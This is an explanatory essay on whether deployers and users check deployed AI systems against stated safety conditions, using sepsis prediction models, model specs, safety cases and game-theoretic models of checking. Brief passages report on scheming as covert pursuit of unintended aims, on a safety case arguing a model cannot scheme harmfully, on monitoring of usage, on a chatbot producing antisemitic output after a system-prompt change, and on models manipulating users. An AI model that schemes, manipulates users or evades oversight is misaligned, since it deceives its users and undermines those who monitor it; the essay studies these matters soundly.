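# Will users and deployers check whether deployed AI systems meet their safety conditions?

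## What safety conditions are and who could check them

Companies that supply AI systems often release them with a written account of what the systems do, how well they do it and what users and deployers must do to use them safely. Users and deployers can take this account on trust or compare it with what happens in practice. Which they will do is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a large hospital group and one person talking to a chatbot at home.

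Suppose a hypothetical small hospital wants earlier warning of sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. It buys the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a real program from the American company Prenosis that uses up to 22 values from a patient's record to compute a risk score between 0 and 100. The US regulator of medical devices, FDA (2024), authorised the program in a letter for patients who are in the emergency department or admitted to hospital, whom doctors suspect of having sepsis, and for whom they have ordered a blood culture. Doctors must read the score together with other laboratory findings and their own assessment, and must not rely on it alone. The regulator's longer decision summary, which Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reproduces, adds that the score is not a patient's percentage chance of having sepsis, and that Prenosis had not evaluated the program in patients under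 18 or validated it for intensive care or for labour and delivery wards.

The summary also gives the ImmunoScore's expected accuracy, an AUROC of 0.81. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model ranks a patient who has sepsis above one who does not. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The 0.81 comes from 746 patients at three hospitals and has an uncertainty range of 0.76 to 0.86.

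Prenosis is the provider, the organisation that makes the system and supplies it to others. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work, and the doctor who orders a score is a user. The patient is an affected person because the system is used on her without her choosing it, as a hiring program is used on a job applicant. Deployers, users and affected persons together are the downstream parties. Someone who talks to a chatbot at home is also a user, but she uses the provider's system without a deployer.

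A deployer can also become a developer of the model it deploys by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on other data, as NTIA points out in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024). This happens in hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers four large US health systems that run a sepsis model from Epic, a leading supplier of electronic health records. All four ran copies fine-tuned on data from their own past patients.

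### Conditions on behaviour and conditions on use

A safety condition is a stated requirement that must hold for a system to count as safe. Some conditions concern the system's behaviour, and the provider must meet them. For example, an error rate must stay below some figure, a chatbot must refuse certain requests, or a safeguard must stay switched on. Others concern how the system is used, and the deployer must meet them. For example, staff must use the system for its intended purpose, a person must review the output, or the input data must be of the right sort. For the ImmunoScore, the 0.81 is a condition on behaviour, or at least the closest thing to one that the hospital gets. The blood culture, the age limit and the ban on relying on the score alone are conditions on use.

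Software can enforce some conditions on use. The ImmunoScore requires 12 of its 22 inputs and estimates the other 10 if they are missing. If the required inputs have not arrived after three and a half hours, it returns no result. Nobody at the hospital has to check that the required inputs are present, but someone does have to order the tests. According to the decision summary, hospitals do not routinely run two of the 12, procalcitonin and C-reactive protein. Software cannot tell, however, whether a doctor relied on the score alone.

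Conditions on behaviour and conditions on use are hard to separate when the measure is accuracy. Epic's documentation for the first version of its sepsis model gives an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies of that model, with more than 900,000 patient encounters, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results ranged from 0.54 at one hospital to 0.72 at two others. Suppose the small hospital runs this model instead and measures 0.54. That number alone does not show whether the provider failed to meet a condition on behaviour or the hospital used the model on patients it does not suit, and each side has a reason to blame the other. Epic's range also described its own tests at three sites and did not promise the same accuracy at other sites.

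Meeting a condition on use can also make a system less useful. For the second version of the model, Epic recommended disregarding scores from the first hour of a patient's evaluation if no blood count was available yet, because those scores varied too much. When Wong and colleagues followed this recommendation, they excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases from the analysis, depending on the site. A hospital that follows the recommendation gets no usable warning for those patients, and the model's accuracy figures do not cover them.

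### Where the conditions are written

A medical device's safety conditions appear in its labelling and instructions for use. The FDA requires makers of sepsis software to include there, among other things, a summary of the validation results, the patient groups for which the software may perform differently, and the situations in which it may not perform as expected. The maker must also have a plan for monitoring performance in real use and telling users the current results. The provider of such software therefore has a duty to check its own conditions on behaviour and report the results to users.

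General-purpose models have no single intended purpose, and their safety conditions are spread across several documents. A usage policy sets out what the provider allows customers to do with the system, so it contains mostly conditions on use. Providers can police these conditions themselves to some extent. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of a model open to anyone with a free account, where an AI assistant monitors activity and flags suspected violations of the usage policy to a member of staff.

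A system card is a provider's report on a model and the tests the provider ran on it. A behaviour specification, or model spec, describes how the provider intends the model to behave, and is the most direct source of conditions on behaviour. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* gives examples of both. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits sexual content involving minors in all circumstances, and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude says that Claude should avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports a test of whether the model respects the order of priority among the instructions it receives.

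The rule on sexual content is much easier to check than the rule on drastic actions, because a single output can show a breach of the first, while applying the second requires somebody to decide what counts as drastic. A condition can also appear in a specification with no matching test in the system card. Chan found that the card for OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3 Codex covers sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running code) and the avoidance of data-destroying actions, but has no clear test of whether the model pauses for approval when it should. When he wrote, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published specifications. Twelve companies have published broader frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, judged many of the commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had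 kept them.

A system that meets a condition on its behaviour at release may later stop meeting it. In July 2025 somebody made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot (a system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message). Grok then produced frequent antisemitic comments. A customer who tested Grok in June would not have found this problem.

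### Safety cases and the work they pass on

The most demanding of these documents is the safety case, which Buhl and colleagues define as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It has four parts: objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case is valid. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases. The argument starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe and has to reach a conclusion about outcomes, so a list of good practices the developer followed does not qualify.

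The scope includes assumptions, which are the part that matters to deployers and users. A safety case shows that if its assumptions hold, the system is safe enough. The provider's tests and reasoning support that conditional claim, but they cannot make the assumptions true. Some of the assumptions are about who uses the system, for what, with which tools and under whose supervision. Where the provider does not control those things, a deployer has to keep the assumption true, and somebody has to notice if it stops being true. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the provider allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and from scaffolding, the software that people build around a model to let it do more. Once improvements exceed the allowance, the provider must prepare a new safety case. But deployers write much of the scaffolding, so the provider may not be the first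 to notice.

Google DeepMind has published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that covers scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developers did not intend. Its first premise is that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming. Its second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found that the first premise depends on an assumption about how the model is used, which is that people oversee it at least as well as a company oversees its employees. DeepMind had not specified what this oversight involved. It had limited the case to "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.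 These assumptions were too vague to check even though Google was both provider and deployer and did not have to communicate them to another organization.

The reviewers recommend that developers publish measurable "validity boundaries" for a safety case, tied to the model version, the deployment context and capability thresholds. They also ask for re-evaluation triggers, which are events such as a model update, a jump in capability or a wider deployment, after which the old argument no longer counts until someone reviews it. The DeepMind case included neither in the form they wanted. The reviewers care about versions because frontier models change continually between major releases, so evidence about one version may not hold for the next. If providers published such boundaries, a deployer could compare version numbers, if the provider disclosed them, and could check the deployment context,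 which it knows better than anyone, but hardly any deployer could measure whether a model had crossed a capability threshold.

Railway signalling has an established way to hand over safety conditions. The supplier of a signalling system lists in its safety case the "safety-related application conditions" that whoever installs, runs and maintains the equipment must meet for the safety argument to hold. IEC, the international body for electrical standards, has a clause on managing these conditions in its signalling standard 62425, and a guide from its European counterpart, CENELEC (2009), contains a diagram of "exported constraints". They are exported in the sense that the supplier's argument depends on conditions only the railway can meet, and the supplier passes those conditions to the railway in writing. The rules are still being updated, and the current European standard on such equipment,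 CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), dates from May. Of the AI documents described above, the ImmunoScore's labelling comes closest to this practice.

### The four steps of a check

A check is a single comparison of a system's observed behaviour or use with a stated safety condition. A formal, documented check is an audit, and repeated checking while the system is in use is monitoring. In every check, the checker has to know the condition, observe the system, judge whether the condition holds, and act on the answer.

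To know the condition, someone at the small hospital must have read that the ImmunoScore is not validated for intensive care, and must remember this when a colleague in intensive care asks for access. To observe whether staff keep to that limit, the hospital needs little more than a list of which wards ordered scores. Observing accuracy takes much more, because the hospital has to establish which patients had sepsis. In the ImmunoScore's validation study, three physicians made that decision.

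Even with good data, it can be hard to judge whether a system meets its safety condition. Wong and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.82 for Epic's second model at the University of Michigan, where Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from its own three sites. Nobody had stated how large a shortfall would count as a breach, and the uncertainty range of the Michigan figure reaches up to 0.83. A small hospital has fewer patients and so a wider range, which may include both the promised performance and a clearly worse one. The AUROC may also be the wrong measure. With the alert level set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients at the four systems had sepsis, so a model can match its advertised accuracy and still overwhelm a ward with false alarms.

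Acting could mean changing the alert level, withdrawing the score from some wards, switching it off or reporting the problem to the provider. NTIA wants providers to tell deployers about intended uses, and deployers to tell providers about actual effects. The person who notices a problem often can't act on it. For example, a nurse may see that the alerts are useless but have no say over whether they continue.

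A failure at any step ends the check, so the chance of completing it is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time, only about 41% of checks are completed. A chatbot user is most likely to fail at the early steps. She may never have heard of a behaviour specification, and, as Chan notes, a user might not recognise that a model has manipulated her. The last step can be easy for her, since she can often just switch to another model.

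A hospital that cannot manage all four steps could hand some of them to a delegated checker, which is an auditor, registry, insurer or regulator that checks on behalf of many downstream parties. A delegated checker can know the conditions and judge the numbers, probably better than a small hospital can. It still needs the hospital to do the observing, because the hospital's records show who received a score and who turned out to have sepsis. It also needs the hospital to act, unless it is a regulator with the power to order a withdrawal.

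## Why a single party's check often does not pay

Each of the four steps of a check takes time, and some take money. A party that would lose little if a safety condition failed may reasonably decide not to check, even when a check would be worth far more to all the people who depend on the system, taken together, than the time and money it takes.

### One party's decision

Suppose a deployer is deciding whether to test a system against one safety condition. Let p be the chance that the system violates the condition, L the loss a violation would cause the deployer, s the share of that loss a check would avert, and c the cost of the check. If the deployer cares only about its expected costs, it should check when

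p × s × L > c.

In an invented example, a small company uses a program to sort job applications and thinks there is a 5% chance that the program's error rate is above the stated limit. If it is, the company would lose $20,000 through bad hires. A test would prevent half of that loss on average, because some of the damage would happen before the test finished and the test might miss the fault. The test is therefore worth 5% × 50% × $20,000 = $500 to the company. If the test costs $3,000, the company should not run it.

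Now suppose 400 companies use the same version of the program and all face these numbers. A single test would be worth $200,000 if all of them received the result, about 67 times its cost. Seven companies would together gain enough to cover it. But a company testing alone would pay $3,000 for a result worth $500 to it, so nobody tests.

The $20,000 includes only the company's loss. Good applicants whom the program wrongly rejects also lose, and these affected persons have no say in whether the company tests. If their losses come to $180,000 per company, one company's test is worth $5,000 to the company and the applicants together, which is more than it costs, but still only $500 to the company. The law can shift some of the applicants' losses onto the company, which raises L.

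The other terms can also be smaller than they look. A check that fails at any of its four steps averts no loss, so if only 41% of checks are completed, s can't be higher than 41% on average. A result also holds only for the version tested. If the $20,000 is a year's loss and the provider replaces the model every three months, each test protects the company for only three months, and its value drops from $500 to $125.

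With the same p and s, a hospital group that could lose $2 million would value the test at $50,000 and should run it without waiting for anyone else. A person who could lose $50 by relying on a chatbot would value a check at $1.25. If she values her time at $20 an hour, she should spend less than four minutes on it.

Conditions on how a system is used often take less work to check than conditions on how it behaves, and a deployer can rarely leave the checks on use to others. A small hospital can go through the list of wards that ordered a sepsis score in perhaps an hour, and no other hospital can do this for it. So a small deployer may sensibly check its own use of a system without testing the system's accuracy.

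### Free riding and the volunteer's dilemma

The 400 companies could each pay $7.50 towards a shared test and receive $500 of value. But a company that refused to pay would still learn the result if the others published it, and would benefit if the provider then fixed the fault. Free riding means leaving a costly check to others because everyone who uses the system benefits from it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that larger groups fall further short of providing enough of such a shared good. *Let George Do It* uses his claim as background for a simple game.

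If a company keeps its test result secret and the provider changes nothing, other companies can't free ride on the test. Each would have to buy the same test itself, and none of them will pay $3,000 for it.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann invented the game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). One volunteer is enough to provide a benefit for the whole group. Each member would rather somebody else did the work, but if nobody does it, they all lose. Diekmann connected the game to the diffusion of responsibility that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané described among bystanders in emergencies.

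To apply the game to checks, suppose N parties decide simultaneously, without communicating, whether to check. If at least one checks, all N gain b. Each party that checks loses c, which is smaller than b. A party that checks is therefore certain to gain b − c, while a party that doesn't check gains b only if another party checks.

Now look for an equilibrium in which every party behaves the same way and holds back with probability q. The other N − 1 parties all hold back with probability q^(N−1), so a party that doesn't check can expect b × (1 − q^(N−1)). A party will leave its choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to it. Setting the two payoffs equal gives

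q^(N−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

This is the formula that Diekmann (1993) gives in a later article, in other letters. The chance that nobody checks is q multiplied by itself N times, which is (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). If a check costs a fifth of what it is worth to each party, the results are:

| Number of parties | Chance that a given party checks | Expected number of checks | Chance that nobody checks |
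|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 1.6 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.16% | 1.6 | 20% |

The expected number of checks hardly changes as the group grows, because each party reduces its own effort to offset the added parties. The chance that nobody checks rises towards c/b but never exceeds it. Each party can expect to gain b − c, the same as if it did the check itself, so it is no better off with 999 others in the group.

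A 20% chance that nobody checks is worse than the certain check a single party would have made, but somebody still checks four times out of five. For the 400 companies, b is $500 and c is $3,000, so checking never pays for any of them and nobody checks. Each would need $600,000 at stake for the $3,000 test to cost a fifth of its value to them. The volunteer's dilemma therefore describes medium-sized and large deployers. Small ones wouldn't check even if they were sure that nobody else would, so free riding is not what stops them.

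The game's prediction that larger groups will more often end up with no volunteer also fits badly with how people behave. In a laboratory experiment reported in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017), people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer. Goeree and colleagues could explain this by adding some randomness to people's choices in the model. They also found that some participants were much more willing to volunteer than others.

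In a large group, somebody is likely to check even if each member is unlikely to. If each of 1,000 deployers had a 1% chance of checking for reasons of its own, such as a curious engineer or a recent scare, the chance that nobody checked would be about 0.004%. This is probably the best reason to expect that somebody will check a widely used system. It applies best to quick checks, since a curious engineer is more likely to spend an afternoon testing a chatbot than to run a study of a sepsis model's accuracy. A check also helps little if whoever ran it doesn't share the result.

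In the original game, every volunteer bears the full cost. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) instead assumes that this cost falls exponentially with the number of volunteers. If the initial cost is low enough, a larger group can be more likely to provide the shared good. This might apply to hospitals that each contributed some patient records to a joint test. It wouldn't apply to users who each try the same prompt on a chatbot, because one person's attempt doesn't make the next person's any easier.

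### When one party is large enough

Suppose one of the 400 companies is a large employer that would lose $2 million from a violation, while the other 399 would still lose $20,000 each. The test is worth $50,000 to the large employer. It knows that the others won't pay $3,000 for a test worth $500 to each of them, so it pays for the test itself instead of waiting for another company to do so. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to provide the shared good alone.

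Two such employers could each wait for the other to run the test. But the test costs only 6% of what it is worth to each, so in the volunteer's dilemma the chance that neither runs it is 0.06 squared, or 0.36%. With ten such employers, the chance that none does is about 4%. Where the stakes are this high, free riding among large deployers shouldn't often prevent a check.

Diekmann's later article covers a group with one "strong" member. Suppose two parties both have enough at stake to check, but checking costs one of them 6% of what the check is worth to it and costs the other 20%. In the equilibrium where both choose at random whether to check, each party's probability of not checking has to make the other indifferent between checking and not checking. The party with more at stake therefore skips the check 20% of the time, and the party with less at stake only 6%. It is hard to believe that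 a big hospital group would check less often because a smaller one cares less. The game also has an equilibrium in which the big group always checks and the small one never does. That seems the better forecast if both can see which of them is bigger, though Diekmann points out that such lopsided arrangements usually require coordination.

A large party's check helps small parties only if the result applies to them. An accuracy figure for one of the fine-tuned sepsis models that Wong and colleagues studied is weak evidence about the standard version, or about a copy that a small hospital might run. A large health system that tests its own copy protects its patients, but the small hospital still doesn't know whether the model works for its patients.

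Large customers can also use what they find to get a better product for themselves. If the provider responds to a complaint by adjusting only that customer's copy, the others gain nothing. A complaint is more likely to help other customers when everyone uses the same version of a chatbot, because the provider usually can't fix a fault for one customer alone.

### What bank deposits suggest

Small depositors in a bank have a similar problem. In *The Prudential Regulation of Banks* (1994), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole concluded that small depositors need somebody to represent them. In ordinary companies, they argued, lenders watch the managers and can step in when things go badly, by refusing to renew a loan or by forcing a reorganisation. Managers behave better because they know this. A bank's lenders are largely its depositors. *Banking and finance a policy panel in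 honor of Mathias Dewatripont's retirement* summarises the argument that small, scattered and often insured depositors lack the information, incentive and coordination to monitor managers and step in.

A public or private body therefore has to act for depositors. A summary of the book at the bookseller Schweitzer Online lists the work that depositors leave undone: screening, auditing, writing covenants (conditions attached to a loan) and intervening. These tasks correspond roughly to the steps of a check, which are setting the conditions, seeing whether they hold and acting if they do not.

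Much of this applies to AI. A chatbot user has little information about the model, little reason to pay for more, and no easy way to organise with millions of strangers. The argument is even stronger for affected persons. A depositor chose her bank and can take her money out, whereas a job applicant may not know which program ranked her and can't opt out without giving up her chance at the job.

Small depositors and chatbot users have weak incentives to check for different reasons, though. Deposit insurance is designed to remove most of a small depositor's loss, so her L is close to zero. Whoever backs the insurance then faces a large loss if the bank fails, and so has a reason to supervise it. A chatbot user has a small L because each mistake usually does her little harm, and no insurer routinely covers the combined loss from millions of small mistakes. The argument explains why users would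 benefit from a representative, but not why anyone would become one.

The other difference is that a bank is solvent or insolvent for all of its depositors at once, so one inspection of its accounts is enough for all of them. Only some safety conditions are like this. Whether a chatbot refuses a certain request is much the same for all of its users, but the accuracy of a sepsis model varies from hospital to hospital, so a representative would have to check it separately at each one.

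The argument also applies to small depositors, but large creditors can protect themselves much better. A hospital group with its own data scientists resembles a large creditor. Individual users, affected people and deployers too small to run their own tests need a representative most.

### How many people read the terms

One objection is that not everybody has to check, because sellers compete for the customers who do. Lawyers and economists have made this argument about the standard terms in consumer contracts. In the version by Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde (1979), some buyers read the terms and refuse bad ones, and the seller can't tell these buyers from the rest. If enough buyers do this, the seller does better by offering good terms to everyone, including those who don't read them. The argument has had practical influence. When a US appeals court enforced a restriction in a software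 licence in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Judge Easterbrook wrote that competition among vendors is what protects consumers.

The share of shoppers who must read the terms before a seller gains by improving them depends on how much of its margin the better terms would use up. In a simplified version of the seller's decision, suppose it earns a margin m on each sale with bad terms, good terms cost it k more per sale, and every reader refuses to buy on bad terms. If a share g of shoppers read, the seller earns m − k per shopper with good terms and (1 − g) × m with bad ones, so good terms are more profitable only if g is greater than k/m. If good terms would use up a tenth of the margin, more than a tenth of shoppers have to read. In Schwartz and Wilde's own examples, the required share was between 20% and about a third.

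*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) measured how often software shoppers look at licence agreements. It used records of every web page that a panel of US households visited in January 2007, and examined visits to 66 software companies that posted their licences online without making buyers click through them. Shoppers looked at the licence in 55 of 120,545 visits to the companies that charged for their software, or about 0.05%. Among people who began to pay, with each person's visits over the month combined, the share was 0.17%, the paper's highest figure for paid software under any definition.

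Even the people who opened a licence mostly didn't read it. They spent a median of 29 seconds on the page, but the average licence was 2,277 words long, which takes an adult eight to ten minutes to read. The published version of the study, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), covers 48,154 monthly visitors to 90 companies and again reports one or two readers per thousand shoppers.

Bakos and colleagues also estimated what it would cost sellers to include maintenance and support, a term that favours buyers. Offering it would cost sellers more than losing every informed customer, and they thought this would probably remain true if ten to a hundred times as many customers read the licence. They did not conclude that software licences are unfair, since a seller might offer decent terms to protect its reputation.

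The few people who read the licences behaved roughly as the cost-benefit rule predicts. They were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, where they had more reason to be suspicious and p was presumably higher. Older people and those with higher incomes also opened licences more often, perhaps because they found the reading easier or had more time. If users of AI systems reason the same way, they will look least closely at the big, familiar providers whose chatbots most people use.

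People have to know a condition before they can check it, and this study suggests that very few consumers get that far. Easier access probably wouldn't help much, because opening a licence online already takes almost no effort, as Bakos and colleagues note. The effort of reading and understanding the licence seems to be what stops people. A behaviour specification is also freely available and also takes effort to read.

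The comparison needs care because a licence is mostly about legal rights that a buyer expects never to need, while a user might care more about whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice. People can also learn about a condition from a friend or a news story without opening the document. The 0.17% figure comes from a study of households, so it applies to individual users and perhaps to the smallest firms. A hospital signing a contract for a sepsis model may well have a lawyer who reads it.

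A small share of users can also be a lot of people. If a chatbot has 100 million users and one in a thousand reads the provider's specification, it has 100,000 readers. That is plenty if one person has to discover a fault and make it public, but far too few if the provider changes course only when it loses customers, because losing 0.1% of its users would hardly affect it. So users may be reasonably good at finding faults that are visible in ordinary conversation, but they have little power to get them fixed unless a discovery spreads to people who never read the specification.

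### A model in which users learn when to check

The calculations so far treat p as fixed, but providers can respond to how often users check. If users check often, an unsafe provider loses customers. If most providers become safe as a result, users have less reason to check, and being unsafe becomes profitable again. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this and defines trust as checking less often, which makes trust measurable.

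The model has a population of users and a population of providers, which the paper calls creators. One user and one provider meet for a number of rounds, r. A provider is either safe, which costs it c in every round, or unsafe. A user follows one of five strategies:

- Always adopt the system and never check.
- Never adopt.
- Adopt at first, check in every round, and stay only if the provider was safe in the previous round. This is tit-for-tat, a standard strategy in game theory.
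- Start like the constant checker, but after a certain number of safe rounds in a row begin to trust the provider, adopt regardless, and check only occasionally. If one of these checks reveals an unsafe provider, return to constant checking.
- Start like the constant checker, but after a certain number of unsafe rounds in a row give up on the provider and look only occasionally to see whether it has become safe.

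A user gains b_u per round from a safe system and μ × b_u from an unsafe one. The risk factor μ (mu) is at most 1, and is negative if the unsafe system does net harm. Each check lowers the checker's payoff by ε (epsilon). A provider gains b_c per round when a user adopts its system, but also incurs a penalty v if that system is unsafe.

Averaged over all rounds, a user who always checks gets b_u − ε from a safe provider. She gets μ × b_u / r − ε from an unsafe one, because she is harmed once and then leaves. The unsafe provider earns (b_c − v)/r from her, because she uses it for only one round.

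In the main simulations, b_u and b_c are both 4, μ is −0.2, c is 0.5 and there are 10 rounds. Trust or distrust takes three rounds in a row to establish, after which the user checks a quarter of the time. A user who comes to trust a safe provider therefore checks in 47.5% of the rounds on average. The table below shows the payoffs from the paper's formulas using these numbers, a checking cost of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1.

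| User's strategy | User's payoff, safe provider | User's payoff, unsafe provider | Safe provider's payoff | Unsafe provider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 4.00 | −0.80 | 3.50 | 3.90 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Always check | 3.50 | −0.58 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| Check, then trust | 3.76 | −0.58 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| Check, then give up | 3.50 | −0.32 | 3.50 | 0.39 |

Suppose a safe answer from a chatbot saves its user four minutes. A checking cost of 0.1 is then six seconds per answer, 0.5 is 30 seconds, and 1 is a minute. An unsafe answer wastes 48 seconds, which is a mild harm.

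Users copy the strategies of successful users, and providers copy those of successful providers. Three simple outcomes can be stable in the long run. If unsafe systems do net harm (μ below zero), the population can settle into a state where providers offer unsafe systems and no users adopt them. If unsafe systems are still useful on balance and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety, all users adopt unsafe systems. If the penalty is larger than the cost of safety, providers offer safe systems and all users adopt them without checking.

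In the model, the safe outcome depends only on the penalty, not on the cost of checking, because an unsafe provider pays the penalty even when none of its users check. Some institution must therefore be catching violations without users' help. Users' checks matter most when the penalty is too low to keep providers safe by itself.

In the simulations of very large populations, the penalty (0.1) is smaller than the cost of safety (0.5). When a check costs 0.1, providers quickly become safe, and most users end up checking providers and giving up on unsafe ones. When a check costs 0.5, the population cycles. Blind adoption is often the most common strategy, and providers exploit it by becoming unsafe. More watchful users then increase in number, and providers become safe again. When a check costs 1, most users start by adopting blindly, providers become unsafe, and users abandon the technology.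 Safety among providers does not recover.

Bashir and colleagues describe the low-cost result as a move towards the state where everyone adopts safe systems without checking. But that state does not meet their own condition for stability here, because the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety. Providers must therefore be staying safe because some users still check.

Simple arithmetic on the paper's payoffs helps to explain the cycles. Compare always adopting with always checking. The constant checker pays ε more in every round. In return, when the provider is unsafe, she suffers the loss of 0.8 in one round out of ten, which saves her 0.72 per round on average. If a share a of providers is safe, blind adoption is better when

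ε > 0.72 × (1 − a).

At a checking cost of 0.5, blind adoption beats constant checking once more than 31% of providers are safe. At 0.1, more than 86% have to be safe. Above 0.72, blind adoption beats constant checking even if every provider is unsafe, although never adopting is then better than either. Blind adoption needs a higher share of safe providers to beat a user who learns to trust, because she checks less. That share is 48% at a checking cost of 0.5 and 93% at 0.1.

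If every user either adopts blindly or checks constantly, providers do better by being safe as long as more than about 11% of users check. That threshold is lower than the 20% or more in Schwartz and Wilde's examples because the checkers in this model leave after one bad round. It is still about 65 times the highest share of readers that Bakos and colleagues found among software buyers. At a checking cost of 0.5, users start to do better by not checking once just a third of providers are safe, and providers start to do better by being unsafe once about nine in ten users have stopped checking.

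The thresholds depend heavily on how harmful an unsafe system is. If μ were −5, an unsafe system would do five times as much harm as a safe one does good. At a checking cost of 0.5, blind adoption would then beat constant checking only if more than 97% of providers were safe. A hospital that would bear such a loss itself should therefore keep checking even when the share of safe providers is well above the level at which a chatbot user could sensibly stop.

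The paper also tests whether the results hold under other assumptions about how people learn. In smaller populations of 100 users and 100 providers, where chance plays a part, having the two trust-based strategies available raises adoption at every checking cost, but these strategies are the most common only when a check costs up to about 0.2. In another set of simulations, where users and providers learn by trial and error from their own experience, safety survives higher checking costs. Enough users still check at a cost of 1 to keep providers from becoming unsafe, and safety collapses only at a cost of about 2, half the benefit of the system. If the simulated users and providers experiment more, 56% of providers are still safe at a cost of 2. If they learn faster and experiment less, safety collapses at 1. The direction of the effect is fairly robust, but a cost of 0.5 or 1 is not a reliable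 estimate of the tipping point for real users.

The model leaves out several things that matter for the forecast, including shared findings. A user in the model can't learn from another user's check, so nobody can free ride on published findings. Users who adopt without checking do benefit when other people's checks keep providers safe, but each still has to discover for herself that a provider is unsafe. If findings were shared, a few checkers could warn everybody, but each user would also have less reason to check.

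In the model, every check also shows correctly whether the provider was safe in that round. A check of a sepsis model on a few hundred patients is far less reliable, and a check that is often wrong is worth less at the same price. The paper lists other simplifications, including that all users are equally able to monitor, which removes the difference between a hospital group and a person at home.

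The payoffs are also odd in that a constant checker who meets an unsafe provider leaves after one round but keeps paying for checks in the other nine. One could defend this as watching for the provider to improve. But if she paid only while using the system, constant checking would look better. At a checking cost of 0.5, blind adoption would then win only if more than 57% of providers were safe, instead of 31%. At a cost of 1, it would need more than 38%, whereas under the original payoffs it always wins. At a cost of 0.1, the threshold would rise only from 86% to 88%.

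### Checking the regulator instead of the system

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, models regulators as a third population with interests of their own. A regulator can enforce the rules, which costs money, or cut corners. In the basic version, users can only trust a system and adopt it or stay away, and they can't tell a good regulator from a bad one. Regulators then always earn more by cutting corners, however heavy the official penalties for unsafe providers are. Providers therefore have no reason to be safe, and users adopt only if even an unsafe system is worth having.

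Rewarding regulators for each unsafe provider they catch helps only sometimes. When users are trusting, the model can enter a cycle in which regulators enforce the rules, providers become safe, regulators stop enforcing because they have nobody left to catch, and unsafe providers return.

Letting users see the regulator's reputation and adopt only if it is good works better. In the model, the regulator receives funding of 4 when a user adopts a system. If enforcement costs 0.5, a regulator with a good reputation keeps its users and comes out 3.5 ahead, so it has reason to enforce. The population can then reach full trust and safe systems. If enforcement costs 5, the funding doesn't cover it and the arrangement fails. Users can end up worse off than if they had trusted blindly, because they avoid systems that would have been useful despite being unsafe.

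Alalawi and colleagues call such users "discerning". These users do much less work than the checkers in *Trust or Check?* because they never examine an AI system. One regulator's reputation can also cover many systems, so a hospital with 30 AI programs that spent two hours on the regulator's record would spend only four minutes per program.

But the model assumes that all users know the regulator's reputation accurately and without effort. Real users would have to look it up, and the evidence on licence agreements suggests that few would. Somebody would also have to find out whether the regulator was catching unsafe systems, and each user would prefer to leave that work to others because everyone could use the result. The link between adoption and the regulator's funding is another strong assumption. It fits a private certifier that collects a fee for each customer better than a public agency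 with a fixed budget, which might lose no money when users stop trusting it.

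## What a check from outside can establish, and at what cost

Suppose a small travel agency puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions. The agency can check a condition such as "fewer than one answer in 1,000 misstates the refund policy", but not "the assistant is reliable", because no particular answer would contradict that. It has some reason to check. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) warns companies that adopt such systems by citing the 2024 case in which Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot's false statements.

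### What providers publish

Providers publish more about how customers may use a model than about how the model behaves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 100 yes-or-no questions to score 13 companies on what they disclose about their main general-purpose model. The index counted a test as repeatable only if the company had released the code and prompts.

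| What the company discloses | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Which uses it allows and forbids | 13 |
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Capability tests that outsiders can repeat | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Risk tests that outsiders can repeat | 1 |
| Evidence of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Safeguard tests that outsiders can repeat | 0 |

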